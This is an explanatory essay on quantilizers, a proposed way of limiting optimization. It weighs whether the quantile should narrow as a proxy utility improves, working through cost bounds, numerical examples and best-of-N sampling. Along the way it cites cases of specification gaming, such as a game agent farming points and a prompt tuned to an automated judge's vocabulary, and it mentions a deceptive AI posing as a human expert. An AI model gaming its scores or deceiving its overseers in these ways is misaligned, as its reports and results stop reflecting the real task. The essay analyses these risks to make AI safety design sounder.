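# Whether a quantilizer should use a narrower quantile when its proxy utility improves

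## How a quantilizer works and what its cost bound says

A quantilizer is a proposed design for a decision-making system. It starts from a set of actions that its designers trust, such as the things a competent person might do in the same position, ranks them by a score, and picks at random from the best-scoring fraction. The smaller the fraction the designers choose, the harder the system optimizes the score and the less it behaves like the trusted person. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, described the idea in a 2015 forum post. A paper followed in 2016 in the proceedings of *AI, Ethics, and Society*, a workshop run by AAAI, a learned society for AI research. GreaterWrong's index page *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. That seems fair, since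 most of the interest lies in a theorem about how much worse than the trusted person such a system can be. The theorem doesn't settle whether designers should respond to a more accurate score by shrinking the fraction, to get more out of the score, or by keeping the fraction the same and taking the improvement as added safety.

### Why maximizing an imperfect score is risky

The score is the proxy utility, U, and what the designers want is the true utility, V. They use a proxy because nobody can write V down in full. A maximizer takes the action with the highest U, which may rank first because it is good or because U overstates its value. The more actions the maximizer searches, the more chances there are for an overrated action to rank first.

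For example, Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, recalls a program that learned to maximize its points in the boat-racing game Coastrunners by driving in a small circle and hitting the same boost repeatedly, without finishing the race. Simulated creatures that evolved for walking speed grew large legs and fell over. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, reports that a change to a language model's prompt raised the pass rate from an automated judge of its reasoning from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had come to include the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the model's precision at its actual task, identifying defects, did not change.

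The general pattern is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who remarked in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) lists four ways this happens. The proxy may be noisy, so that the top-scoring option is on average worse than its score. The proxy and the goal may have been correlated without one causing the other. Someone may manipulate the proxy. Or strong optimization may reach unusual actions, unlike the ordinary ones for which the proxy and the goal agreed. Quantilizers are meant to address this last mechanism, called "extremal Goodhart". *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that whether pushing a measure too far is merely useless or does harm depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between the measure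 and the goal.

### The rule, and ten actions worked by hand

A quantilizer has a proxy utility U, a base distribution γ that gives each action a its trusted probability γ(a), and a quantile q between 0 and 1. It ranks the actions from highest U to lowest and adds up their base probabilities down the list until the total reaches q. These actions form the top slice. The quantilizer then draws one of them at random, in proportion to its base probability, so an action inside the slice has probability γ(a)/q and an action below it has probability zero. If the last action would take the total past q, it gets only the remaining probability.

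When q = 1, the slice is the whole base distribution, so the quantilizer imitates that distribution. As q approaches 0, the quantilizer becomes a maximizer limited to actions the base distribution could have produced.

MIRI's *New paper*, the institute's announcement of Taylor's 2016 paper, gives the example of a system tasked with making money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. The calculation here applies invented numbers to that example. Suppose the system has ten plans to choose from, and the base probabilities reflect how often a human trader would pick each.

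| Plan | Proxy utility U | Base probability (q = 1) | Probability at q = 0.5 | Probability at q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| B | 90 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| C | 80 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 |
| D | 70 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 |
| E | 60 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 |
| F | 50 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 |
| G | 40 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| H | 30 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| I | 20 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| J | 10 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

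Plan A makes the most money but also causes a crash, which the proxy does not measure. The plan's true utility is −400, where doing nothing has a utility of 0. U and V are equal for the other nine plans.

The average proxy utility rises as q shrinks, from 46.2 for the human trader to 70.4 at q = 0.5, 92 at q = 0.1, and 100 for a maximizer. The average true utilities, in the same order, are 36.2, 50.4, −8, and −400. Quantilizing at q = 0.5 beats the human because it drops the poor plans while plan A, the crash plan, stays rare. At q = 0.1, the quantilizer picks plan A one time in five, and the losses exceed the gain from dropping poor plans.

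It matters that the human trader seldom picks plan A. MIRI's announcement describes quantilizing as a precise form of satisficing, which means settling for any action that clears some threshold. A standard objection to satisficing is that building a maximizer to do the job also clears the threshold. A quantilizer can still choose such a plan, but only rarely if people hardly ever do, because q limits how far the plan's probability can rise above the human rate.

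The random draw matters as well. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents whose reward reading is false in a small share of states. An agent that settles in the state with the highest reading may lose nearly all the reward it could have had, because that reading may be false. Suppose instead that it picks at random among all states with high readings, and that such states are plentiful. If 0.1% of states are corrupt and rewards run from 0 to 1, its long-run loss is then at most about 0.06 per step. Picking at random helps because errors in a score tend to occur in the states a maximizer would choose. It would gain nothing if the errors were scattered at random.

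### The cost bound

If every action a has a nonnegative cost c(a), a quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times the expected cost of the base distribution. This theorem holds even if nobody knows the costs.

Write Q(a) for the probability with which the quantilizer picks action a. Inside the top slice Q(a) equals γ(a)/q, and below the slice it is zero. An action that straddles the cut gets only the probability left over, which cannot exceed γ(a)/q either, because the base probabilities down to and including that action add up to at least q. So for every action

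Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q.

No action comes up more than 1/q times as often as it would under the base distribution. For the second step, multiply both sides by c(a) and add up over all actions:

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ Σ (γ(a)/q)·c(a) = (1/q)·E_γ[c].

The left side is the quantilizer's expected cost, and the right side is 1/q times the base distribution's expected cost. Costs must be non-negative because multiplying by a negative number would reverse the inequality.

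The proxy utility is used only in the first step, and only to determine which actions are in the slice. The cost bound is therefore the same however good or bad the proxy is.

In the trading example, let the cost be the loss compared with doing nothing, which is 400 for plan A and zero for the other plans. The human trader's expected cost is 0.02 × 400 = 8. At q = 0.1 the quantilizer's expected cost is 0.20 × 400 = 80, ten times as much, so the bound is tight. If plan H caused the crash instead, the quantilizer would never choose it and its cost would be zero. The worst case arises only when all of the cost is in the top slice.

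According to MIRI, the expected cost of a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times that of its base distribution, and the expected cost of a 0.01-quantilizer is at most 100 times. The same bound applies to the probability of a disaster if a disaster is assigned a cost of 1 and everything else a cost of 0. Suppose a human in this position would cause a disaster once in a million decisions. The upper bound is then one in 100,000 at q = 0.1 and one in 10,000 at q = 0.01. But if the human's rate is one in 50, the bound at q = 0.01 is 2, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. The bound is useful only when the base distribution's rate of disaster is well below q.

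The bound is also relative to the expected cost of ordinary human actions. If that cost is already large, limiting the quantilizer to a small multiple of it does not make the quantilizer safe, a weakness that Taylor's paper acknowledges. The factor 1/q applies to a single decision, and over a series of decisions the factors can multiply.

No other rule can achieve a higher average U with the same level of protection. If a rule must keep expected cost within 1/q times the base distribution's for every possible non-negative cost function, it cannot give any action a probability above γ(a)/q, because a cost that fell entirely on that action would break the limit. To maximize average U under this cap, a rule must give the best-scoring action as much probability as the cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the probability runs out, which is what a quantilizer does. Carey adds that some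 familiar compromises do much worse. A system that maximizes a weighted sum of the score and closeness to human behavior still settles on one fixed action, and where there are very many possible actions, each with a tiny base probability, the possible loss has no limit.

### Damage and overestimate: two costs that fit the same bound

The theorem holds for any non-negative cost, so it can't settle which cost to care about. Taylor applied it to two different costs in two posts that GreaterWrong dates to 28 September 2015 and 9 January 2016. The argument about whether to narrow the quantile comes largely from the difference between these costs.

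The 2015 post gives the example of a harm cost, the amount by which an action's true utility falls short of that of doing nothing, or zero if the action does no worse. This cost depends on what an action does to the world, not on its proxy score. The expected harm of the base distribution, h, therefore depends on human behavior, and improving the proxy cannot change it. The quantilizer's expected harm is at most h/q, so going from q = 0.1 to q = 0.01 raises that ceiling tenfold, however good the proxy has become.

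In the 2016 post, which is about Goodhart's law, the cost is the overestimate, U − V. Taylor assumes that the proxy's error, averaged over the base distribution, is no more than some number k. Nothing is known about where the error lies, so the post treats V as if an adversary had chosen it within that limit. The adversary has no reason to make any action better than its score, so the overestimate is never negative and the bound applies:

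E_Q[V] ≥ E_Q[U] − k/q.

The right-hand side is the guaranteed value, the least true utility that the quantilizer can deliver on average. Demski and Garrabrant explain that the term k/q reflects the worst case, in which all of the overestimation falls in the top slice. They also use the formula to choose q, setting q = k/r, where r is the largest acceptable expected overestimate. A smaller k means a more accurate proxy. If the proxy improves so that k halves, q can halve too and the bound on the expected overestimate stays the same. Whether halving q is the best use of the improvement depends on how fast U rises as the slice narrows.

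Taylor's k limits the size of the proxy's error in either direction. If it limited only the net error, large underestimates on some actions could offset large overestimates on others. Under that weaker assumption, Carey finds that the guarantee falls by a further b(1 − q)/q if true utility can exceed the proxy by up to b. If there is no limit on how far true utility can exceed the proxy, only pure imitation still has any guarantee.

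The trading example shows that the two costs can change differently when the proxy improves. The proxy overestimates plan A by 100 − (−400) = 500, so the average error is 0.02 × 500 = 10, and at q = 0.1 the ceiling on the overestimate is 100. If the designers halve the proxy's error on plan A, plan A scores −150 and the average error drops to 5. The 2016 formula then lets them narrow q from 0.1 to 0.05 and keep the ceiling at 100. But the human trader still picks plan A one time in 50, so the expected harm of the base distribution is still 8, and narrowing q doubles the ceiling on harm from 80 to 160. The actual harm falls to zero because plan A is now at the bottom of the ranking. The designers can't know this, since they would have removed plan A if they had known it caused the crash.

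The two ceilings are not quite independent. If an action scores at least as well as doing nothing but is actually worse, its overestimate is at least as large as its harm. So if every action in the top slice scores at least as well as doing nothing, k/q is a ceiling on expected harm as well as on the expected overestimate. In the example, at q = 0.05, that ceiling is 100, while the ceiling based on the record of human behavior is 160. A designer may quote the lower figure only if k is right, which requires k to include the remaining error on plan A, a single error of 250 on an action that a human takes one time in 50.

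## The case for narrowing the quantile as the proxy improves

Shrinking the quantile q raises the mean proxy score of the top slice, but it also raises the possible loss from the proxy's error, k/q, where k is the limit on average error. According to the argument for narrowing, designers should choose the q that maximizes the mean score minus this possible loss. That q falls when k falls, so designers who improve the proxy but leave q unchanged are using too wide a slice.

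The first part of the argument comes from Taylor's 2016 post. The adversary who chooses V does the most damage to any rule for picking actions by putting the whole overestimate on the action whose probability the rule raises most relative to the base distribution. For any given limit on that increase, a quantilizer has the highest mean score, so the rule with the best guarantee must be a quantilizer for some q. If that guarantee is negative, the system should do nothing. Taylor's proof doesn't give the value of q, but a short calculation does.

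### The best quantile for a given error

Write m(q) for the mean score of the top slice. The guaranteed value is

G(q) = m(q) − k/q.

It helps to think of k as a fixed bill that the actions in the slice share. Widening the slice spreads the bill more thinly but brings in actions with lower scores. As with any average, adding an action raises G if its score is above the current G and lowers it if its score is below. So the designers should keep widening the slice until the next action's score equals the guaranteed value. Call that score t. Then m(q) − k/q = t, which rearranges to

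q · (m(q) − t) = k.

The left side is the average amount by which scores exceed t across the whole base distribution, with scores below t contributing zero. The best quantile uses the threshold t at which this average equals k. The top slice is everything that scores above t, and the guaranteed value is t.

In the trading example from the previous section, the average error is 10. Plans A to E make up the top 40% of the base distribution and have a mean score of 75.5. The possible loss is 10/0.4 = 25, so the guarantee is 50.5. Adding plan F, which scores 50, would lower the guarantee slightly, and dropping plan E, which scores 60, would also lower it. The best q under the rule is therefore 0.4.

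If the designers halve the error on plan A, plan A falls to the bottom of the ranking and k stays at 5. The best slice becomes plans B, C and D, with q = 0.28 and a guarantee of 61.4. If the designers kept q at 0.4, the guarantee would be 60.5. Narrowing is the right response by this standard, but it accounts for only about one point of the eleven-point gain.

The formal core of the case is that if the distribution of scores stays the same, a smaller k always raises t, so the best slice narrows or stays the same width. But improving a proxy usually changes the scores too. Removing noise from a score tends to pull its extremes in, and selecting hard gains less when the scores are bunched together. If all the scores shrink to a quarter of their former spread while k only halves, the best slice gets wider. So q should shrink when k falls relative to the spread of the scores.

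### Three distributions of scores

How fast q should fall depends on how scores thin out toward the top. The following calculations apply the rule to three standard shapes.

If scores are uniform between 0 and 1, the average excess above t is (1 − t)²/2. Setting this equal to k gives q = 1 − t = √(2k).

Exponential scores with a mean of 1 have no maximum, but only a fraction e^(−t) of actions score above t. The average excess is also e^(−t), so q = k and the guarantee is ln(1/k).

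A Pareto distribution has a much heavier tail. With exponent 2 and a minimum of 1, the fraction scoring above t is 1/t² and the average excess is 1/t. This gives t = 1/k and q = k².

| Scores across the base distribution | Average error k | Best q | Mean score of top slice | Worst-case loss k/q | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0 to 1 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Uniform, 0 to 1 | 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
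| Exponential, mean 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 4.91 | 1 | 3.91 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 6.30 | 1 | 5.30 |
| Pareto, exponent 2 | 0.02 | 0.0004 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Pareto, exponent 2 | 0.005 | 0.000025 | 400 | 200 | 200 |

The same fourfold improvement in the proxy halves the best q for uniform scores, quarters it for exponential scores, and divides it by sixteen for Pareto scores. The worst-case loss, k/q, halves in the uniform case, stays at 1 in the exponential case, and quadruples in the Pareto case, because at the best q it equals the average margin by which actions in the slice exceed the threshold. As the threshold rises, that margin shrinks for uniform scores, stays the same for exponential scores, and grows in proportion to the threshold for Pareto scores.

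The guaranteed value already subtracts the worst-case loss, so growth in that loss isn't an objection on the argument's own terms. With Pareto scores, the quantilizer could be wrong by 200 on average after the improvement, but its guaranteed value rises from 50 to 200. Someone who trusts k and cares only about average true utility should accept the larger possible loss.

### Gillen's proposal

*Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (Gillen, 2023) makes the most explicit case for letting knowledge of the proxy set the quantile. "Soft optimization" covers methods, such as quantilizing, that stop short of picking the top-scoring option. The usual way to set q is to decide how much expected cost is tolerable and work backward. Gillen objects that designers know neither the cost function nor how much cost is too much. They may, however, know how well the proxy does on ordinary cases.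 The standard machine learning tool for this is a generalization bound, an upper limit on a model's average error on new data of the kind it trained on.

Gillen replaces the single proxy score with a probability distribution over each policy's true utility, which lies between 0 and 1. The distribution's error is the negative logarithm of the density it gives the true utility, averaged over the base distribution, so a higher density means a lower error. The generalization bound caps this error at some number B. As in Taylor's post, the cost bound then limits how far quantilizing can raise the error, and the designers choose the policy distribution with the best worst-case utility across all utility functions consistent with the higher limit. As information about the proxy improves, the amount of optimization rises. The best rule is often a quantilizer, though in some of Gillen's examples it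 also removes the highest scores.

The cost bound covers only non-negative costs, but a negative log density can be below zero. Gillen fixes this by adding a constant, the log of the distribution's highest density, and lists as an open problem that the constant loosens the bound considerably when the distribution is confident. If the distribution is a bell curve with the same standard deviation σ for every policy, and σ correctly describes the errors, then the negative log density plus the constant averages exactly one half, however small σ is. The bound then gives a worst-case loss of σ/√q, so greater confidence, meaning a smaller σ, lowers the loss proportionally. The difficulty arises when confidence varies between policies, because the most confident estimate sets the constant for all of them.

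In the comments on the post, a reader observed that the method limits the damage from errors in the proxy but does not eliminate it. Gillen agreed and added that the damage should stay constant as the proxy and the optimization improve together. By Taylor's measure of error, this is exactly true only for exponential scores. For bounded scores, including those in Gillen's own setting, where utilities cannot exceed 1, the damage shrinks toward zero as k falls because the threshold approaches the maximum. For Pareto scores, the damage grows in absolute utility as k falls but stays at half of the slice's mean score.

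Designers could keep the loss constant by using Demski and Garrabrant's formula q = k/r, where r is the largest acceptable expected overestimate. But unless scores are exponential, the guarantee would be lower than the best available. With uniform scores and r = 0.1, lowering k from 0.02 to 0.005 would reduce q from 0.2 to 0.05, which is too narrow, and the guarantee would be 0.875 instead of 0.90. With Pareto scores and r = 50, the same change in k would reduce q only to 0.0001, which is too wide, and the guarantee would be 150 instead of 200.

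### When to imitate or do nothing

When k is at least the gap between the mean and lowest scores, no selection is worth the risk and the best q is 1. That gap is 0.5 for the uniform scores above, 1 for both the exponential and the Pareto scores, and 36.2 in the trading example. If every action has the same score, the gap is zero and selecting gains nothing, so any error makes imitation the best choice.

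Doing nothing is best when the guaranteed value is less than the value of doing nothing, which is zero in the trading example. All ten plans have positive scores, and their average is 46.2, so even imitation has a negative guaranteed value when k is above 46.2. When k is between 36.2 and 46.2, the formula recommends imitation.

Designers often know more about how well imitation works than the formula assumes. If they have a record of how well people do, they don't need to estimate it by subtracting k from the proxy's mean score. The quantilizer's guarantee then has to exceed people's recorded average. In the example, the human trader's true average is 36.2, well below the quantilizer's guarantee of 50.5. At k = 20, the best guarantee would be about 30, so a designer who knew the trader's results would do better to copy the trader.

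The argument for narrowing also doesn't justify full maximization. When there are very many actions and each is rare, k/q grows without limit as q approaches zero, and it eventually exceeds the gain in score whenever the base distribution has a finite mean score. The best q is therefore above zero for any k above zero.

If designers knew all of the proxy's errors, they would not need to randomize over a quantile. *AISC team report: soft optimization, Bayes and Goodhart* (2023), from the remote research program AI Safety Camp, considers this limiting case. It argues that an agent with well-calibrated beliefs about the true utility should always take the action with the highest expected true utility given the score. This differs from maximizing the raw proxy because the expectation already discounts suspiciously high scores. The team doubts that any real agent could hold such beliefs. Prior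 assumptions are hard to specify, optimal actions usually lie where designers have little data, and maximizing under mistaken beliefs brings back Goodhart's law. The analysis supports narrowing in one respect, because randomness helps cope with errors that designers can't model, and better knowledge leaves fewer of them.

### The same trade-off in language models

Theorists of language models have reached similar conclusions about the common method of best-of-N sampling. A model drafts N answers to a prompt, a reward model trained to predict quality scores them, and the system returns the top-scoring one. No answer becomes more than N times as likely as it was under the original model, so N corresponds to 1/q.

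*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) measures the reward model's error by ε, the root of its mean squared error on the original model's answers. Its bound on the shortfall from a good comparison policy has two parts. More drafts are more likely to include a good answer, which shrinks the first part roughly in proportion to 1/N, but they also make an overrated answer more likely to win, so the second part grows as ε√N. Balancing the two, and ignoring a logarithmic factor, gives a best N proportional to ε^(−2/3), so N should rise fourfold if the error falls to an eighth. The bell-curve version of Gillen's bound has the same exponent. Its loss is σ/√q, and with uniform scores the best q is σ^(2/3).

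However, the squared-error measure changes which rule is best. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N can fall short of the best achievable result even when N is chosen perfectly. They construct an optimal alternative that gives each answer extra weight in proportion to how far its score exceeds a threshold, whereas a quantilizer weights everything above the threshold equally. A single parameter controls how cautious the rule is. Its best value is proportional to ε, so selection should still be harder when the reward model is better.

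Taylor's optimality proof shows that a quantilizer is the best response to a limit on average error, but it is no evidence that designers face such a limit. One commenter on Gillen's post pointed out that almost any sensible way of restraining an optimizer is optimal against some adversary, so how much weight the proof deserves depends on how closely its adversary resembles the real problem.

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) proposes drawing at random from the top 1/M of answers by score, which is a quantilizer with q = 1/M. The paper judges a system by its win rate, the chance that its answer beats a fresh answer from the original model, rather than by numerical reward. The proxy's error ε is the rate at which it disagrees with the true reward about which of two ordinary answers is better. The loss from this error is at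 most Mε, or ε/q, the same form as Taylor's term. The paper also proves that no method limited to sampling and scoring answers can improve on the resulting trade-off by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

The uniform calculation applies here because a win rate depends only on an answer's rank, and ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Measured by the proxy, the top fraction q of answers has a win rate of 1 − q/2. Subtracting ε/q gives a lower bound on the true win rate, and this bound is highest at q = √(2ε). So q should be 0.2 for a reward model that gets 2% of pairs wrong, and 0.1 for one that gets 0.5% wrong. Copying the original model gives a win rate of 0.5, so the bound guarantees that quantilizing does better only if the reward model gets fewer than one pair in eight wrong. A tighter bound would raise that threshold.

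These results are the best evidence that the case for narrowing holds beyond Taylor's assumptions. But Sriraman and Block's theorem is about winning comparisons, and losing with a disastrous answer counts the same as losing with a dull one. The theorem therefore doesn't support narrowing the quantile in a system whose rare mistakes could be very harmful.

### What a fixed quantile wastes

The practical argument for narrowing is that it lets a quantilizer benefit more from a better proxy. MIRI describes a quantilizer's utility function as the part that could make it more useful than a digitized human, because it steers the system toward good outcomes in novel ways, while the base distribution keeps its strategies predictable. How much the utility function contributes depends on q. If q never changes, the guaranteed value can't rise above the mean score of the original slice, even with a perfect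 proxy. For the exponential scores above, designers who chose q = 0.02 when k was 0.02 and kept it there would never get a guarantee above 4.91. Designers who narrowed q as k fell would exceed 4.91 before k reached 0.007.

Designers may also bypass a limit that is stricter than it needs to be. Gillen concedes that capping optimization by what designers know about the proxy will strongly limit a system's capabilities until methods for learning human values become very good, and that designers will be tempted to bypass the cap. A commenter worried that they would keep allowing a little more optimization, each step seeming harmless, and notice the threshold only after crossing it. Gillen replied that a q derived from theory may be less tempting to tamper with than one chosen by hand. This hope is modest, but it's a fair point against holding q at an old value for no stated reason.

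The limits on capability can be severe. Gillen suggests, as a very rough guide, that a quantilizer with q = 0.001 over human actions is about as intelligent as the best person in a thousand. By the formulas above, justifying that q requires an average error as low as 0.001 if scores are exponential, and 0.0000005, or one two-millionth of the range of scores, if they are uniform. If scores are Pareto, an error of 0.03 is low enough, because the highest scores are so large that even a rather inaccurate proxy seems worth following.

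The next calculation estimates how much designers would lose by keeping the old q. They start with the best q for k = 0.02, then measure k at 0.005. The calculation compares the guarantee if they keep q with the guarantee if they narrow it to the new best value, then repeats the comparison assuming the measurement was wrong and k is really 0.01.

| Scores | Guarantee before the improvement | Hold q, k = 0.005 | Narrow q, k = 0.005 | Hold q, k really 0.01 | Narrow q, k really 0.01 |
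|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.80 | 0.875 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Exponential | 3.91 | 4.66 | 5.30 | 4.41 | 4.30 |
| Pareto | 50 | 87.5 | 200 | 75 | 0 |

If the measurement is right, narrowing q does better than holding it fixed with all three distributions. Holding q fixed captures three quarters of the available gain with uniform scores and a little over half with exponential scores. It forfeits most of the gain only with Pareto scores, where the case for narrowing looks overwhelming. But if k is twice what the designers believe, narrowing gains nothing with uniform scores and does slightly worse than holding q fixed with exponential ones. The error does the most harm with Pareto scores, where narrowing eliminates the guarantee entirely, while holding q fixed would still guarantee 75.

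## The case for keeping the quantile fixed

The case for narrowing assumes that designers want the highest average true utility and know the proxy's average error, k. Designers who chose the quantile q to limit harm used a formula that doesn't include k, so a better proxy gives them no reason to change q.

### A quantile set by a harm budget

Suppose a person in the quantilizer's position causes a disaster once in 100,000 decisions, and the designers will accept one in 10,000. Call the human rate h and the budget H. By the cost bound, the quantilizer's rate is at most h/q, so the bound keeps the system within budget only if

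q ≥ h/H.

Here q must be at least 0.1. At q = 0.05, the ceiling would be one in 5,000, which is twice the budget, no matter how good the proxy is.

The rule does let q fall if the base distribution becomes safer. If h drops to one in 200,000, q can fall to 0.05. Carey treats the people who supply the base distribution as teachers, who may leave things out of the score as long as they demonstrate them properly. Better teachers can lower both h and k, whereas a better score lowers only k. If h is already above H, no q is wide enough, and even imitation exceeds the budget. This can happen where ordinary actions tend to turn out either very well or very badly, which MIRI lists among the settings quantilizers handle poorly. The harms there count in full against the budget, but the offsetting benefits don't count.

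The designers also need to know h. Watching 300,000 human decisions without seeing a disaster would let them conclude, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below one in 100,000. But the system would probably sample from a model of human behavior, which may have a different rate. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post about building quantilizers from language models, warns that a model prompted to act as a good person may imitate someone who only believes they are good. Keeping the best of many samples adds the risk of choosing something no human would do, such as the work of a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant biologist. The post concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying model to the extent that it is more powerful. One commenter thought this trade-off mattered less than whether the base distribution was safe. But the two interact, because the ceiling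 on the chance of disaster is the base distribution's disaster rate divided by q. If the model's rate is really three in 100,000, the ceiling is three in 10,000 at q = 0.1 and six in 10,000 at q = 0.05.

One reply is that h/q is only an upper bound, and actual harm can be far lower. Let s be the share of the base distribution's disasters that score high enough to enter the top slice. The quantilizer's actual disaster rate is then hs/q. The upper bound assumes s = 1, but a better proxy may rank harmful actions too low to enter the slice. If s falls to 0.1, the rate at q = 0.05 is two in 100,000, a fifth of the budget. If disasters are spread evenly across the ranking, s equals q and the quantilizer is no more dangerous than the person at any q.

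This reply is correct if the proxy has improved on the harmful actions, but proxies can improve in other ways. The trading example can show this, again with invented numbers. Plan A earns the most and crashes the market. Suppose the old proxy gets each plan's profit wrong by 20 points, independently and with equal chance of being too high or too low, and the new proxy gets every profit right. Neither proxy measures crashes. The average error falls from 29.6 to 10, so the new proxy is about three times as accurate. But the old proxy sometimes scored plan A too low for the top 10%, while the new one always places it there, so expected harm at q = 0.1 rises from 50 to 80. If the designers also narrowed q in proportion to the error, to about 0.034, expected harm would reach about 237. Holding q at 0.1 would keep expected harm within the ceiling of 80 with either proxy.

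So a harm budget lets designers narrow q once they can show that s has fallen. To show this from the record of ordinary behavior, they need a collection of disasters to rank. If one decision in 100,000 is a disaster, finding thirty takes about 3 million decisions. Designers could write test cases by hand much faster, but those would cover only the disasters they had thought of.

### How much of the gain a fixed quantile keeps

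Designers who keep q fixed still benefit from a better proxy, because the guaranteed value rises whenever k falls. In the earlier example with uniform scores, keeping q at 0.2 when k fell from 0.02 to 0.005 gave a guarantee of 0.875. Narrowing q to 0.1 added only 0.025 to the guarantee, and it doubled both the worst-case loss, from 0.025 to 0.05, and the ceiling on harm.

How favorable this trade-off is depends on how much the proxy improves and how the scores are distributed. The next calculation starts with the best q for the old error and gives the share of the available gain that designers get by keeping q fixed.

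| Average error divided by | Uniform scores | Exponential scores | Pareto scores, exponent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 98% | 95% | 91% |
| 2 | 85% | 72% | 50% |
| 4 | 75% | 54% | 25% |
| 100 | 55% | 21% | 1% |

When the proxy improves only slightly, keeping q fixed captures nearly all of the available gain in guaranteed value, whatever the distribution, because that value barely changes with q near the best q. But the ceiling on harm, h/q, rises whenever q narrows. For example, if scores are exponential and the error k falls from 0.02 by a factor of 1.1, narrowing q to match adds about 0.004 to a guarantee of about 4 and raises the harm ceiling by 10%. A designer who cares about harm at all should leave q alone after an improvement of that size.

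Narrowing the quantile also takes more computing time. Halving q halves the set of acceptable actions, which adds one bit of optimization, but the system then has to draw about twice as many samples to find an acceptable action. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that training a bigger model for longer would probably be a better use of that computing time. A commenter suggested avoiding the extra sampling by training a second model on the filtered outputs.

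However, holding q fixed loses most of the gain in the lower right of the table. Small improvements also add up, because the loss depends on how far the error has fallen since the designers last set q. A team that holds q fixed after each modest improvement can therefore end up far short of the best guarantee. This argument supports changing q rarely, but it doesn't justify never changing it.

However, narrowing is most dangerous under the distribution where it helps most. In the Pareto case, the fourfold improvement lowers the best q from 0.0004 to 0.000025. If people cause a disaster once in 100,000 decisions, the ceiling on the quantilizer's disaster rate rises from 2.5% to 40% per decision. Someone who accepted the higher ceiling to get a guarantee of 200 instead of 87.5 would need to be very sure that the score accounted for the disasters.

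### Decisions that interact

All of this concerns a single decision, and according to MIRI, ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Taylor's 2015 post shows why with two simple games. In each game, the system chooses a number between 0 and 1 and receives that number as its score, and the base distribution is uniform. If a quantilizer with q = 1/8 plays the games separately, both of its numbers are at least 0.875. If it treats the two numbers as one choice, it draws from the best eighth of all pairs, which are the pairs that add up to at least 1.5.

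Now suppose that harm occurs only when both numbers are at least 0.875. The base distribution produces such a pair once in 64 tries. A quantilizer over pairs produces one in every eight tries, which is 8 times as often and within the cost bound. Playing the games separately scores higher on average, 1.875 against about 1.67, but it produces such a pair every time, which is 64 times the base rate, the square of the quantilizer's factor of 8.

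With three separate decisions, the limit is 1/q³, which is 1,000 times the base cost at q = 0.1 and 8,000 times at q = 0.05. Halving q doubles the limit for one decision, but multiplies it by eight for three decisions and by 1,024 for ten.

The harm budget becomes much stricter as a result. If h and H now refer to a whole run of decisions, and the budget stays at ten times the human rate, q must be at least 0.46 for three decisions, 0.79 for ten, and 0.98 for a hundred, where the system does little more than imitate people.

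Compounding also weakens the argument from accuracy. Suppose the designers halve the proxy's average error over runs of three interacting decisions and want to keep the same ceiling on the overestimate. They can cut q from 0.1 only to about 0.079, whereas halving the error for a single decision would let them cut it to 0.05.

The compounding disappears if each decision does its own damage and doesn't change the situation in which the system makes later ones. Each decision's expected harm is then at most 1/q times the human figure, so the total is at most 1/q times the human total. Halving q doubles that limit, however many decisions there are. Much ordinary damage is roughly like this, such as the damage from bad advice to unrelated customers.

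Taylor warns against assuming that costs are additive, using a deliberately odd example. A trading program buys or sells one share each minute. Another computer records the trades as ones and zeros and, after a million of them, runs the record as a program. The base distribution buys half the time, so no individual trade can be more than twice as likely as usual, and adding up costs trade by trade will rate every possible sequence as at most twice as costly as normal trading. One of those sequences could be the code of a hostile AI. Taylor doesn't think that quantilizing each trade separately would produce it, but the example shows that a designer who assumes additive costs can miss a harm of any size if it comes from the combination of actions. A more mundane example is a series of access permissions that are each routine but together give one account control of a network.

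A designer who suspects such combinations can quantilize over whole plans, which brings the limit back to 1/q. In *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, Gillen proposes doing this step by step, sampling each action given the earlier ones from a distribution over complete plans. This is the same as quantilizing each action if the actions contribute to cost independently, and it behaves like quantilizing over combinations if they interact. A commenter objected that plans rarely split up so neatly. Gillen thought that approximate splits might be enough, or that the system could correct them by rejecting some samples, but had not worked on the problem.

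Quantilizing over whole plans also lowers performance, as the lower earnings in Taylor's example show. A team under pressure to get more from its system may well prefer to quantilize each decision separately, which is when narrowing q is most dangerous.

### Many small cuts

The commenter on Gillen's post worried that designers would allow a little more optimization at a time. That process would be hard to stop because the harm from each step is hard to detect. Starting from q = 0.1, 22 successive cuts of 10% bring q just below 0.01 and raise the harm ceiling tenfold, but each cut raises it by only 11%. Suppose disasters occur at the budgeted rate of one in 10,000 and rise in proportion to the ceiling. The team would see the higher scores from a cut almost at once, but by the usual statistical standards it would need about 13 million decisions at each setting to detect the added disasters.

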